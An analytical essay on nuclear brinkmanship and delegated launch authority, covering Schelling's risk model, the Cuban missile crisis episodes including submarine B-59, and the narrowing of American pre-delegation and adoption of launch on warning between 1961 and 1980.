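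Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the bottom, rather than a cliff edge where a person can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Two people roped together go down the slope without knowing exactly where they will start to slide. He defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war that one does not completely control.

Schelling's purest example was a small black box with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner shows the Russians that the wheel will spin once a day, that each spin carries a stated probability of total war, and that it will keep spinning until they meet his demands. He cannot stop it before then. Like Kahn's machine, the box is automatic, but it creates a small risk each day, whereas Kahn's machine makes destruction certain once triggered. Schelling thought the probability had to be small when the threat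 was meant to make the other side act, because the threatener runs the risk from the moment he makes the threat and must be able to bear it until the adversary complies.

In real crises the uncertainty would come from false alarms, panic, misread intentions and the way governments make decisions. Schelling included delegation, because part of a decision may fall to someone with delegated authority, who might not decide as the president would have. Eisenhower had treated that possibility as a defect and edited his instructions to reduce it. Schelling thought it also gave an adversary a reason to be careful, even if Washington never mentioned it.

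### How often could a device fire by mistake?

A device that deters by creating risk also creates risk when nobody is challenging it. The following illustrative figures compare the two effects.

If a challenger gains 1 by pressing successfully and loses 100 if war follows, its expected gain at a probability of war p is (1 − p) − 100p, or 1 − 101p. The expected gain is negative when p exceeds 1/101, just under 1%, so a threat of certain war carries about a hundred times the risk needed to deter this challenger. Schelling derived the general rule that, for a loss of X, the risk must exceed 1/(1 + X).

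Suppose a defender loses 1 to each successful challenge and 100 in a war, and the chance of a challenge is 10% a year. The defender then installs a device that carries a 1% risk of war per challenge, which is just enough to deter an adversary who knows the odds. The chance of a challenge falls to 2% a year, but not to zero, because some threats fail however large they are. According to Schelling, a threat can fail because, for example, the message never arrives, the threatener has misjudged the adversary's aims, or the adversary has already committed himself to going ahead.

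| Arrangement | Chance of a challenge each year | Risk of war per challenge | Defender's expected yearly loss, before mistaken firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 10% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Device the adversary knows about | 2% | 1% | about 0.04 |
| Device the adversary does not know about | 10% | 1% | about 0.20 |

The loss with a known device is 0.02 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100), or 0.0398, so the device reduces the defender's loss by about 0.06 a year. A mistaken firing causes a loss of 100. The defender is therefore better off without the device if it fires by mistake more than about 0.0006 times a year, or once in roughly 1,660 years, even though it prevents four-fifths of the challenges.

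Higher stakes make the requirement stricter. If each side would lose 1,000 in a war, a risk of 0.1% per challenge is enough to deter, but the device can then misfire only about once in 16,600 years. Schelling's own formula for accidental fulfillment seems less strict, allowing a risk of nearly 1% with a war loss of 100, because he was analyzing a single encounter in which the adversary would certainly press without the threat. A permanent device can misfire on any day, and in this example nine years in ten contain no challenge for it to prevent.

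Kahn's guesses about accidental war give some idea of how strict the limit in the example is. He said it would be hard to convince him that the risk from all causes was above 1 in 10 a year, and he considered even 1 in 100 unsatisfactory because nobody could live with it indefinitely. One in 100 is about 16 times the limit. A government could not easily find out whether its device met the limit, because a device that misfired ten times as often as the limit allows would still have about an 83% chance of running for 30 years without an accident.

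### What the adversary has to know

In the last row of the table, the adversary does not know the device exists, so it challenges as often as before, and the defender's expected loss doubles. The Soviet Union's decision to keep Perimeter secret is therefore puzzling, because a hidden device, like Eisenhower's secret orders, cannot deter and is useful only after deterrence has failed.

The adversary also has to believe the device is real. In Schelling's example, the owner of the black box demonstrates it to the Russians, because an announcement could be a bluff. Schelling also saw, as Feaver and Geers do, that such proof can help the enemy defeat the weapon. Even a convincing demonstration might have a modest effect, since Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) found somewhat inconsistent evidence that automation makes nuclear threats more credible or effective.

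The adversary must know exactly what sets the device off, or it may trigger retaliation by accident. But an adversary that knows the exact threshold also knows how far it can safely go. If it knows that Kahn's computer responds only to five explosions, it can plan an attack with four. Schelling saw the same problem in Berlin, where the West was clearly committed to the western sectors but its commitment to the city as a whole was unclear. The Soviets could expect the West to choose the more lenient reading of its duty, and it did so when the Wall went up.

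Knowing all this does not help a government that cannot control its own side. Schelling would have made severe threats only if he could be sure that Soviet leaders understood the consequences and "would have control over themselves." An allied army or a local commander might set off the device against the Soviet leaders' wishes.

### When both sides commit

The advice to commit first is equally good for both players. Kahn pointed out that since both would try it, the game might well end in disaster. This could happen even if neither side thought the dispute was worth a war, because each may expect the other to back down and learn too late that the other has also made itself unable to. Committing faster doesn't solve the problem, because a commitment is useful only after the other side has received and understood it. If two governments switch on automatic retaliation systems in the same hour,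 both give up the last clear chance to avoid disaster.

Kahn feared that alerts could escalate in a similar way. A sensible commander who receives an ambiguous radar warning will take a precaution, such as sending up recallable bombers, while he waits for confirmation. The other side may see the bombers and take a precaution of its own, which looks to the first commander like confirmation of the attack. Each step also removes some of the weapons' normal safeguards. If machines took those steps automatically, the exchange could run through several rounds before anyone asked what the other side was doing.

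Schelling preferred risk that rises by degrees. He described the Western forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the danger of general war would grow as an enemy advanced. If a threat of certain war fails because the adversary has misjudged it, the threatener must start the war or lose credibility. When the threat carries only a one-in-twenty chance of general war, the threatener still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding that war if the threat fails, and the adversary has a warning it can still act on.

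Schelling nonetheless noted that a more automatic black box might be less dangerous, because an adversary who knows the owner cannot switch it off has no reason to wait and see whether he will. That argument holds only if the adversary can and will give in. If a box had a 1% chance of starting a war each day and neither government yielded, the cumulative chance of war would pass 50% on the 69th day. Graduated risk gives two stubborn governments more time than a doomsday machine would, but that time helps only if they use it to back down.

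Governments may also draw the wrong lesson from surviving a dangerous crisis. Schelling compared such a government to a person who has survived one round of Russian roulette. The survivor has little reason to think the next round will be any safer.

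## Delegated nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, officers far from Washington and Moscow held nuclear weapons that they may have been able to fire. The Soviet Union had secretly shipped ballistic missiles to Cuba. On October 22 President John F. Kennedy announced their discovery and a naval blockade of the island, and his commanders prepared to invade. Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to withdraw the missiles. Eisenhower's advance orders remained in force throughout the crisis. Evidence about the Soviet side began to emerge 30 years later, and some writers have concluded from it that delegated weapons nearly started a nuclear war.

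### General Pliyev's authority

General Issa Pliyev commanded almost 43,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. Besides the ballistic missiles, he had short-range tactical nuclear weapons for repelling an invasion. Soviet military documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show how this arsenal grew. The plan that Soviet leaders approved in June included 80 warheads for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles. In September Khrushchev added 12 warheads for Luna rockets and six bombs for IL-28 aircraft, which brought the total to 98 tactical weapons. He turned down a Defense Ministry proposal for 18 more short-range missiles.

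Only Moscow could order the use of the ballistic missiles. The National Security Archive believes that the crews could not have launched them without codes from Moscow, but *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes Soviet codes of this period as a weaker safeguard. A unit compared the code in its orders with one that the General Staff had distributed in advance. Crews could use the code to confirm that an order was genuine, but it did not prevent them from firing without an order, and Soviet weapons did not yet have coded locks. The main physical obstacle to an unauthorized launch was that specialist troops stored the warheads apart from the missiles.

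Officers in Cuba had the means to launch the tactical weapons, but historians disagree about whether they had permission. On September 8 the Defense Ministry drafted an order that would have let Pliyev use them if the Americans attacked and he could not reach Moscow. According to *Warsaw Pact*, the draft also required that all other means of defense first prove insufficient. These terms resembled Eisenhower's. The defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed the order. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, presented the draft at a conference in Havana in 1992. He said it matched oral instructions that commanders had received before leaving for Cuba, and other Soviet veterans agreed.

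Moscow's orders became stricter as the crisis grew. On the night of October 22, Soviet leaders debated whether Pliyev should use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion. Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel a landing, but excluded the missile forces and all nuclear warheads from that order. Five days later, using code names for himself and Pliyev, Malinovsky wrote, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, 1962). He made no exception for a commander who had lost contact with Moscow, the case that the September draft had covered.

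The National Security Archive sees the October 27 telegram as indirect support for Gribkov, because Soviet leaders would have had less reason to issue such a forceful ban if nobody in Cuba thought he had permission. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Sergey Radchenko instead attributes the repeated bans to Moscow's need to spell out the rules for a deployment that was new to the Soviet armed forces and had no established procedures. He concludes that Pliyev "probably" never had advance authority, but admits that much depends on that word. Radchenko and the historian Vladislav Zubok reached a similar view in a 2023 article, quoted in Haas (2023), *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis*. They used files that the Russian Defense Ministry declassified in 2022, according to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*.

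Both explanations may be partly right, since an officer could have taken a conversation in Moscow as permission even though no minister had signed anything. The dispute mainly concerns the weeks before October 22. From that date Pliyev had no authority to use any nuclear weapon on his own, although he may soon have had more within reach. On the nights of October 26 to 28, Soviet troops unloaded tactical warheads from the ship *Aleksandrovsk*, because Moscow still planned to leave those weapons in Cuba.

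Podvig writes that Soviet planners of the 1960s expected to have time to delegate launch authority in a crisis if they needed to. In Cuba, Khrushchev's government instead tightened its control as the danger rose.

### What Washington knew

American intelligence detected no nuclear warheads in Cuba during the crisis. Military planners assumed that the ballistic missiles had nuclear warheads but discounted the possibility of tactical ones, even after a reconnaissance photograph showed a Luna launcher on October 25. Analysts also mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for a conventional coastal-defense weapon, so they did not realize that Soviet troops could destroy the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay.

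On November 2, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that the invasion plans were "adequate and feasible" as long as nobody used battlefield nuclear weapons. The Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days without any nuclear explosions, according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2012). Because the tactical weapons were secret, they did not deter Kennedy from considering an invasion.

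The National Security Archive judges that Soviet forces would very probably have fired tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo against a landing. Radchenko thinks reaching that conclusion from an unsent draft takes "quite an imaginative leap". The ban makes deliberate nuclear use in the first salvo less likely than the Archive suggests, but nobody can know whether every Soviet officer would have obeyed it while under bombardment and unable to reach Moscow.

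The tactical warheads stayed in Cuba for more than a month after Khrushchev's promise, which had not mentioned them. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet deputy prime minister, went to Havana to negotiate with Fidel Castro and at first proposed to train Cuban soldiers to take over all the remaining weapons. Castro then ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American planes, and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan decided that Moscow could not control Castro. On November 22 he told Castro that an "unpublished law," which he had probably invented, forbade the transfer. Castro begged to keep the warheads, pointing out that the Americans did not know about them and that his army could hide them in caves. The last warheads left Cuba on December 1.

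### Submarine B-59

Malinovsky's telegram listed missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft, but not the torpedoes on four diesel submarines, which took their orders from the navy. The submarines had left northern Russia on October 1 for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried one nuclear torpedo with about the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb, and the Americans hunting them did not know this.

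The US Navy had orders to make the submarines surface and identify themselves, without attacking them. Its ships used practice depth charges, which were explosives the size of hand grenades. When McNamara explained the method on October 24, Kennedy raised a hand to his face and closed his fist, according to his brother Robert. That day the Navy issued a notice that four or five harmless explosions meant a submarine should surface and head east. The State Department sent the notice to Moscow, but the Soviet captains later said they never received it (National Security Archive, 2012).

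On October 27 American destroyers and aircraft closed in on the Soviet submarine B-59, commanded by Captain Valentin Savitsky. Its batteries were almost empty, and the temperature in its compartments was around 50 degrees Celsius. Savitsky could not reach Moscow, and the crew knew about the crisis only from snatches of American public radio.

The best-known account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio interception team. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes about four hours of explosions close to the hull, then a stronger blast that made the crew think they were finished. Savitsky, exhausted and furious, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to prepare it. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted. "We will die, but we will sink them all." He then controlled his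 anger, consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded the submarine B-4, gave a different version in a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive (2022) summarizes. He placed the danger after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, Savitsky climbed to the conning tower at night, mistook the searchlights and gunfire of low-flying planes for an attack, and ordered an urgent dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

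Arkhipov's only known public statement, a talk at a Moscow conference in 1997, contains no such order. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he recalls that planes passed 20 to 30 meters above the tower and fired more than 300 shells. The searchlights blinded Savitsky, who "physically could not give any orders." By the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov added that a commander could have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or around it. He did not mention his own part in the events.

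All of these accounts date from 1995 or later, at least 33 years after the event, and Savitsky had died before the 1997 conference. Arkhipov was the only witness on the tower to describe the scene publicly, and he had a reason to say little, because he regarded the press report based on Orlov's story as part of a campaign to defame the Soviet armed forces. Orlov and two other officers from B-59 supported the claim that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, but none of them saw the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was on another submarine. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order.

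The documents from 1962 establish much less. The deck logs of American destroyers show that they dropped practice depth charges and that B-59 surfaced on the evening of October 27. A report the Soviet commanders drafted that December does not mention an incident on board. The National Security Archive takes the omission as a sign that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret, but the report would look the same if there had been little to hide.

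### Permission to fire the torpedoes

The submarine crews had custody of their nuclear torpedoes, so no separate unit had to bring them a warhead from storage. Accounts differ on when they could use them. According to the National Security Archive, the captains had oral instructions to fire if an American attack breached the hull. The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms* reports that they had no specific instructions. Arkhipov quoted a written order that covered only conventional weapons. It let the commander use them if the head of the navy instructed him to or if his submarine came under armed attack. Arkhipov asked whether gunfire alongside the boat was an armed attack. Eisenhower had worried about a similar question, but he had months to consider it.

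In a popular version of the story, Arkhipov prevented a nuclear war by casting the deciding vote. Peace News reports that Savitsky needed both Arkhipov and Maslennikov to agree, and that Arkhipov refused. Orlov's published recollection describes a consultation but no vote or refusal.

Events on a second submarine, B-130, give some evidence that crews needed permission from headquarters to arm a nuclear torpedo. While practice charges were exploding around the submarine, its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one. The officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo warned him that they could not arm it without that permission. Shumkov later told his subordinates that he had never intended to use it, "because we would go up with it if we did." By this account, he gave the order to impress the political officer on board.

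Another submarine, B-75, had orders closer to pre-delegation than anything known about B-59. It carried two nuclear torpedoes and had instructions to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if they came under attack. Burr and Blanton report that the Soviet navy recalled it after Kennedy announced the blockade, before those orders were tested.

### American interceptors and Norstad's authority

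American forces also sent usable nuclear weapons toward a possible clash. A U-2 spy plane on a flight to sample the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests strayed into Soviet airspace after the northern lights kept its pilot from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American F-102A interceptors, whose only missiles were nuclear, took off from Alaska to escort it home. Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be*, dates this to October 27, the same day as the events on B-59.

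An American interceptor pilot who met a Soviet fighter would have had only nuclear missiles to fire. Eisenhower had authorized nuclear weapons for air defense in 1956, but it is uncertain whether Soviet fighters chasing a stray U-2 spy plane would have counted as attackers. The U-2 ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska, and there is no sign that any American pilot was about to fire.

Some accounts also say that General Lauris Norstad, the American commander in Europe, was given authority during the crisis to use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces attacked. There is little evidence that he received new authority, and he may not have needed it, since Eisenhower's orders already gave his command conditional authority. OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence* (2020) quotes an official review from the Kennedy years, which found that units in Europe had orders not to fire nuclear weapons, or make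 final preparations to fire them, without authority from the American commander there. The rule restrained everyone below Norstad but did not specify how much he could decide for himself.

### The false warnings

The political scientist Scott Sagan collected many of the American errors in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, and Hayes (2018) summarizes them in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*. On October 25 a bear climbing a fence set off a security alarm, which led to a false alert at another base, where crews prepared nuclear-armed interceptors for takeoff. Three days later a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile launch from Cuba and warned Strategic Air Command. A software test was simulating such a launch when a satellite happened to appear on the screen.

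A check against the other radars in the network should have exposed the Moorestown error, but those radars were not working, and nobody had told the operators to expect a satellite. The doubt ended when the predicted time of impact in Florida passed without an explosion. Eisenhower's conditions for the SAC commander were a real protection, because the commander could still reach the president and no warhead had exploded. A president relying on launch on warning could not have waited for the predicted impact.

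Sagan also found that commanders had made weapons ready with little supervision. Crews in Montana rushed new Minuteman missiles into service without proper certification. On October 26, the Air Force launched an unarmed test missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California while it was fitting other missiles there with nuclear warheads. Senior leaders did not know, and Soviet observers could have taken the launch for the start of an attack. Senior officials oversaw the American missiles in Turkey but not the nuclear-armed aircraft on alert there.

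### How close delegation came to causing a war

According to an account from George Mason University, Savitsky's order brought a world war closer than Kennedy or Khrushchev knew. Radchenko, by contrast, cites a historian who put the chance of nuclear war through Savitsky's actions at "exceedingly small." The cases differ in whether anyone was able to fire, had permission to fire, or was about to fire.

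| Weapon | Physical ability to fire | Permission | Nearest approach to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles in Cuba | Doubtful without the stored warheads | None | No sign that Moscow intended to fire |
| Tactical weapons in Cuba | Yes, once warheads left storage | Disputed before October 22, none afterward | The invasion never came |
| Torpedo on B-59 | Probably | Disputed | The captain may have ordered it readied |
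| Torpedo on B-130 | Probably | Needed headquarters' approval, according to an officer on board | The captain said he never meant to fire |
| Missiles on Alaska interceptors | Yes | Uncertain | No sign that a pilot was about to fire |

The two submarines are the only places where anyone appears to have talked a captain out of something or objected to an order. Pliyev never had to refuse, because the Americans did not land. On B-59 the danger came from a usable weapon, lost communications and signals the crew could not interpret, and it would have existed even if Savitsky had no permission to fire. The evidence therefore does not show that delegation caused the incident. An invasion of Cuba would have been a much harder test, and the outcome would have depended on whether officers followed Moscow's ban or the oral instructions that some of them remembered.

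Those who think the danger has been exaggerated point to the caution of Khrushchev and Kennedy. Khrushchev was horrified when Castro hinted at a nuclear strike on the United States. Radchenko notes that both leaders had lived through the Second World War, in which Khrushchev lost a son, and thinks this made the crisis less dangerous. Local restraint also worked, since nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Burr and Blanton credit "cool heads, professionalism, and some amount of luck."

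The leaders' caution mattered most where they knew about a weapon and could reach whoever held it. Khrushchev could send Pliyev a ban and ask him to confirm receipt, but Savitsky was out of contact. Kennedy worried about a clash with a submarine but did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. On B-59, the outcome depended on a few men aboard and the Americans above them. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* gives some of the credit to Gary Slaughter, a 23-year-old ensign on the *Cony*, one of the destroyers signaling to the submarine. If Ketov's version is right, a blocked stairway also helped.

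Orlov himself thought an accident was more likely than a deliberate launch. Joseph Bouchard, a Navy captain who studied the American operations, also thought the biggest danger was an accident, such as the unintended firing of a torpedo. Orders about who could authorize a launch would have done little to prevent an exhausted crew from making a mistake with a damaged boat and a live warhead. Burr and Blanton think the United States would have answered even an accidental nuclear explosion with nuclear weapons. American carriers in the area had nuclear depth charges on board.

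## How Washington narrowed advance authority, 1961 to 1980

On January 19, 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster briefed Kennedy on how a president would govern in a nuclear emergency. In his *Memorandum for Record* (1961), Goodpaster describes showing Kennedy the satchel of emergency documents that later became known as the football. According to Burr (2025), Goodpaster also showed him a booklet with information on the advance orders to commanders.

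Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, objected to those orders within days. The State Department's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination* dates his memorandum on old policies that needed review to January 30. Bundy warned that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you." This could happen without a decapitating strike, if fighting broke out abroad while the president was alive but could not be reached by telephone.

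Kennedy let the orders stand. No released document explains why, but he may have had nothing to replace them with. In the same months, a Pentagon group was warning McNamara that a Soviet strike could easily destroy the high command, and canceling the orders would have made such a strike more tempting. The orders remained in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban crisis a year later.

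The National Security Archive suggests that the Cuban missile crisis turned McNamara against pre-delegation. In January 1963 he told other officials that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest," because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He wanted the president alone to decide how to respond. But in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's pre-delegation instructions. Johnson approved it on the understanding that it was basically the same as the original.

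That autumn Johnson's election opponent, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about pre-delegation, and Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson never corrected the record.

Kennedy had meanwhile made it easier for a president to order a nuclear strike himself. Early in 1962 he asked the Joint Chiefs what he would have to say to their war room to launch a strike at once, and how the officers there would know the order was genuine. By November the White House had a folder of emergency procedures for the satchel, and in July 1963 Kennedy received a handbook of the options in the war plan. These measures reduced the chance that a slow procedure would leave a general to decide alone, but they would not help if the president was dead.

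### Locks on the weapons

Kennedy and Bundy were also worried about American weapons assigned to NATO allies. They stopped sending more of them to Europe until the government had plans to fit them with locks called permissive action links. The official purpose, as quoted by the National Security Archive, was to prevent "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one." In the June 6 White House memorandum *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon under NATO commands, including those with American forces.

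The early locks were electromechanical switches, each opened by a single four-digit code. Pershing missiles used one type. Several kinds of bomb, including the B43 and the first B61, used another, which the crew could unlock in flight with a controller in the cockpit. The Joint Chiefs were unenthusiastic, arguing that no single device could improve both safety and readiness and that the weapons in Europe were already safe enough.

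In March 1963 the government gave Project PAL the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). That August the Defense Department put off a decision on permissive links for the Minuteman missiles in the United States until it had a feasibility report, as its memorandum *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows.

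How much the locks interfered with the advance orders depended on who held the codes. If only Washington had them, a general who lost contact could not use his authority. If he had them too, he could still act on the orders, and the locks restrained everyone below him. That would have enforced Eisenhower's rule that only a handful of senior commanders should have the authority. But no lock could check whether an attack was "major" or whether the president was out of reach. The general's headquarters was also a target, and if it was destroyed before it sent the codes, the weapons that depended on it would stay locked.

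### Furtherance

By March 1964 the advance orders were code-named Furtherance. The Joint Chiefs briefed Johnson on them on March 4, and his military aide took notes on who would decide if commanders could not reach the president. The vice president came first, and if there was none, "then the power is in McNamara's hands." The country had no vice president then, and by law the Speaker of the House was next in line. Burr (2012) points out this discrepancy in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*. In an emergency, two civilians could have had a claim to give a general orders.

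On October 14, 1968, Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, told Johnson that the existing Furtherance orders required commanders to carry out "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing. This requirement became public only in 2012, with the release of *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968).

Clifford recommended three changes. Commanders could respond against one country instead of both, and could limit the response if the attack was small or accidental. They would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, "not nuclear as is now in the plan." They would also receive a second document summarizing American nuclear agreements with foreign governments. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, called the change essential and the old orders "dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson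 approved the changes the next day.

The old orders suited only an all-out attack by the Soviet Union and China acting together. Eisenhower's instructions referred to "Sino-Soviet forces," but by 1968 the two governments were bitter rivals. If a single Soviet missile, launched by mistake, had destroyed Washington and killed Johnson, a commander who obeyed his orders would have attacked both countries with everything available, even though China had no part in the war. Estimates for the 1960 unified war plan put the deaths from such an attack at 108 million in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China.

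War planners had already dealt with part of this problem. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had complained that it was "unfair" to attack China if it had done nothing, and a revised plan, SIOP-63, let the president order forces to spare any country on the target list. But Furtherance applied when there was no president to give that order. Burr infers that the 1964 instructions did not tell commanders to spare China themselves, in which case the option to spare it was lost whenever Furtherance applied.

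Burr describes the required response as nearly automatic. A person still had to judge that an attack had taken place, but could not then choose the size or targets of the response. If the president was still alive and learned that a missile had been fired by accident, he could have discarded the plan.

Under the revised orders, the commander now had to judge who had attacked, whether the attack was deliberate, and how large a response was enough, perhaps with Washington destroyed and half his communications gone. The released papers do not define a "limited response." Even so, the worst mistake he could make under the new orders was roughly what the old orders had required.

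Burr sees the rule on conventional attacks as a step toward a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The step was modest, because the rule applied only to commanders acting without a president, and a president could still order first use. But it removed the authority that had troubled Bundy most, under which a general who could not reach the White House could turn a conventional battle into a nuclear war.

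Johnson narrowed the delegation without ending it. The new instructions set out how the main commanders could pass on their "personal authority" if they became unavailable, and restated that the 1956 air defense authority still applied. It is unclear why Johnson made the change only in the last months of his presidency. Officials had been exchanging papers on Furtherance since 1965, but most of them are still secret.

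### The reported change of 1976

Johnson's staff passed the Furtherance file to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Whether Nixon kept or changed the 1968 orders is unknown. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Citing Feaver's 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*, they report that in 1976 the government planned to revoke some, if not all, of the delegations dating from the 1950s.

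That is evidence of a plan, but no published order shows that anyone carried it out. Blair's research indicates that some form of pre-delegation lasted until at least the late 1980s. Both accounts could be right if the government canceled only some of the authority, or canceled it and later restored it. Under Carter and Reagan, officials drew up elaborate plans to keep a legal successor alive and in contact with the forces. Those plans might have made pre-delegation unnecessary, but the public record does not show whether they did.

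Official secrecy on the subject has been inconsistent. When reviewers released a 1968 cable on carrying out the war plan, they blacked out an opening paragraph about presidential control that the government had already published in the late 1990s.

### Keeping the decision with the president

Better warning was another way to avoid leaving the decision to a general, because a president who learned of an attack early enough could order retaliation before the attack reached him. In the early 1960s a new radar network was expected to give about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack. Satellites that detected the heat of rocket exhaust entered service in the early 1970s and raised this to 25 to 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). American missiles had also become faster to fire. In October 1962 the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that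 the first 20 Minutemen, once on normal alert, could all be launched in 30 seconds.

McNamara rejected launch on warning. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, quotes a witness who heard him tell an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, "even if that required a force of 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs." He reasoned that if enough missiles could survive an attack, the president would not need to hurry.

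In 1968, SAC planners considered firing on warning the best military answer to one Soviet tactic, in which submarine missiles would explode above the Minuteman fields to keep the Minuteman missiles in their silos (National Security Archive, 2019). They judged firing on warning "politically unacceptable" but expected the objections to fade as warning systems improved.

Unreliable warnings were a serious problem. In a briefing paper for Kissinger, an analyst on Nixon's staff reported that half of the initial alarms from one type of long-range radar were false. He expected the new satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. That was a great improvement, but launching on every alarm would still have started a nuclear war within about a year. Paul Nitze, a veteran official and usually a hawk, said that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Harold Brown,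 a future defense secretary, thought that having the ability to launch on warning would make an attack on the Minuteman fields look risky and unattractive to Moscow.

### How the minutes add up

In a 1975 study, RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. A Soviet missile's flight took 30 minutes, which left roughly 23 minutes to detect and identify the launch, find the president, brief him and let him decide. The contractor McDonnell Douglas was more pessimistic, allowing 11 minutes for the launch crews and another four for messages. Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, said the crews needed three minutes at most.

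Missiles launched from submarines could leave almost no time for a decision. In one scenario in a 1981 Pentagon study, the first strikes on the American command system came only 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface, and no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to allow a decision in that time.

An earlier Pentagon study, from June 1978, accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but concluded that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." Launch on warning was supposed to keep the decision in the president's hands, but the study found that it would need a quick way to transfer authority to a well-briefed survivor if communications with the president failed.

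The option, which officials called "launch under attack," entered the war plan on October 1, 1979, at first only for Minuteman missiles. The Joint Chiefs defined the term in the same way as launch on warning. A Pentagon review had described the option as an interim measure to strengthen deterrence, not a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable.

William Odom, a military officer on Carter's national security staff, wanted the option canceled. He wrote that American sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that the missile fields were really under attack. The option mainly targeted Soviet silos that would be empty by then, and its explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a second wave. The National Security Archive doubts that his memorandum went any further than his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

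### Blair's criticism and the official reply

Blair recalled practicing launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, years before it became a formal option. He later became the most persistent critic of launch on warning. He argued that missiles ready to fire within seconds and a warning system that makes mistakes could together start a war by accident. He also thought that adding the option to the war plan had weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm that a nuclear attack was under way or had already happened.

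Eisenhower's orders to SAC had included that safeguard, and Blair says that commanders with delegated authority would have had to wait for confirmation. The decision to launch had since returned to the president, but a president who launched on warning would be acting on sensor reports alone, which is weaker evidence than Eisenhower had required of his generals.

Officials defended the option because it kept adversaries unsure of the American response. A Reagan directive said that the country did not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner," but that Soviet planners should remain very uncertain about what the United States would do. George W. Bush criticized the high alert level when he was a candidate, and Barack Obama called for reducing the role of launch under attack, but neither president changed the posture.

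The fullest reply came after Congress ordered a study of how to give presidents more time to decide. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) recommended keeping the ability to fire promptly, arguing that it complicates an enemy's plans. But they conceded that a rushed decision carries a greater risk of miscalculation. To reduce that risk, they proposed better preparation for senior advisers, better warning, and forces and communications more likely to survive an attack.

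The last proposal is close to McNamara's position. Chambers and colleagues describe American nuclear forces as already highly survivable. If they are right, a president who waits would lose many of the land-based missiles but could still retaliate from submarines. The case for launching the land-based missiles on warning would then rest mainly on how much the threat to do so adds to deterrence, which nobody has measured.

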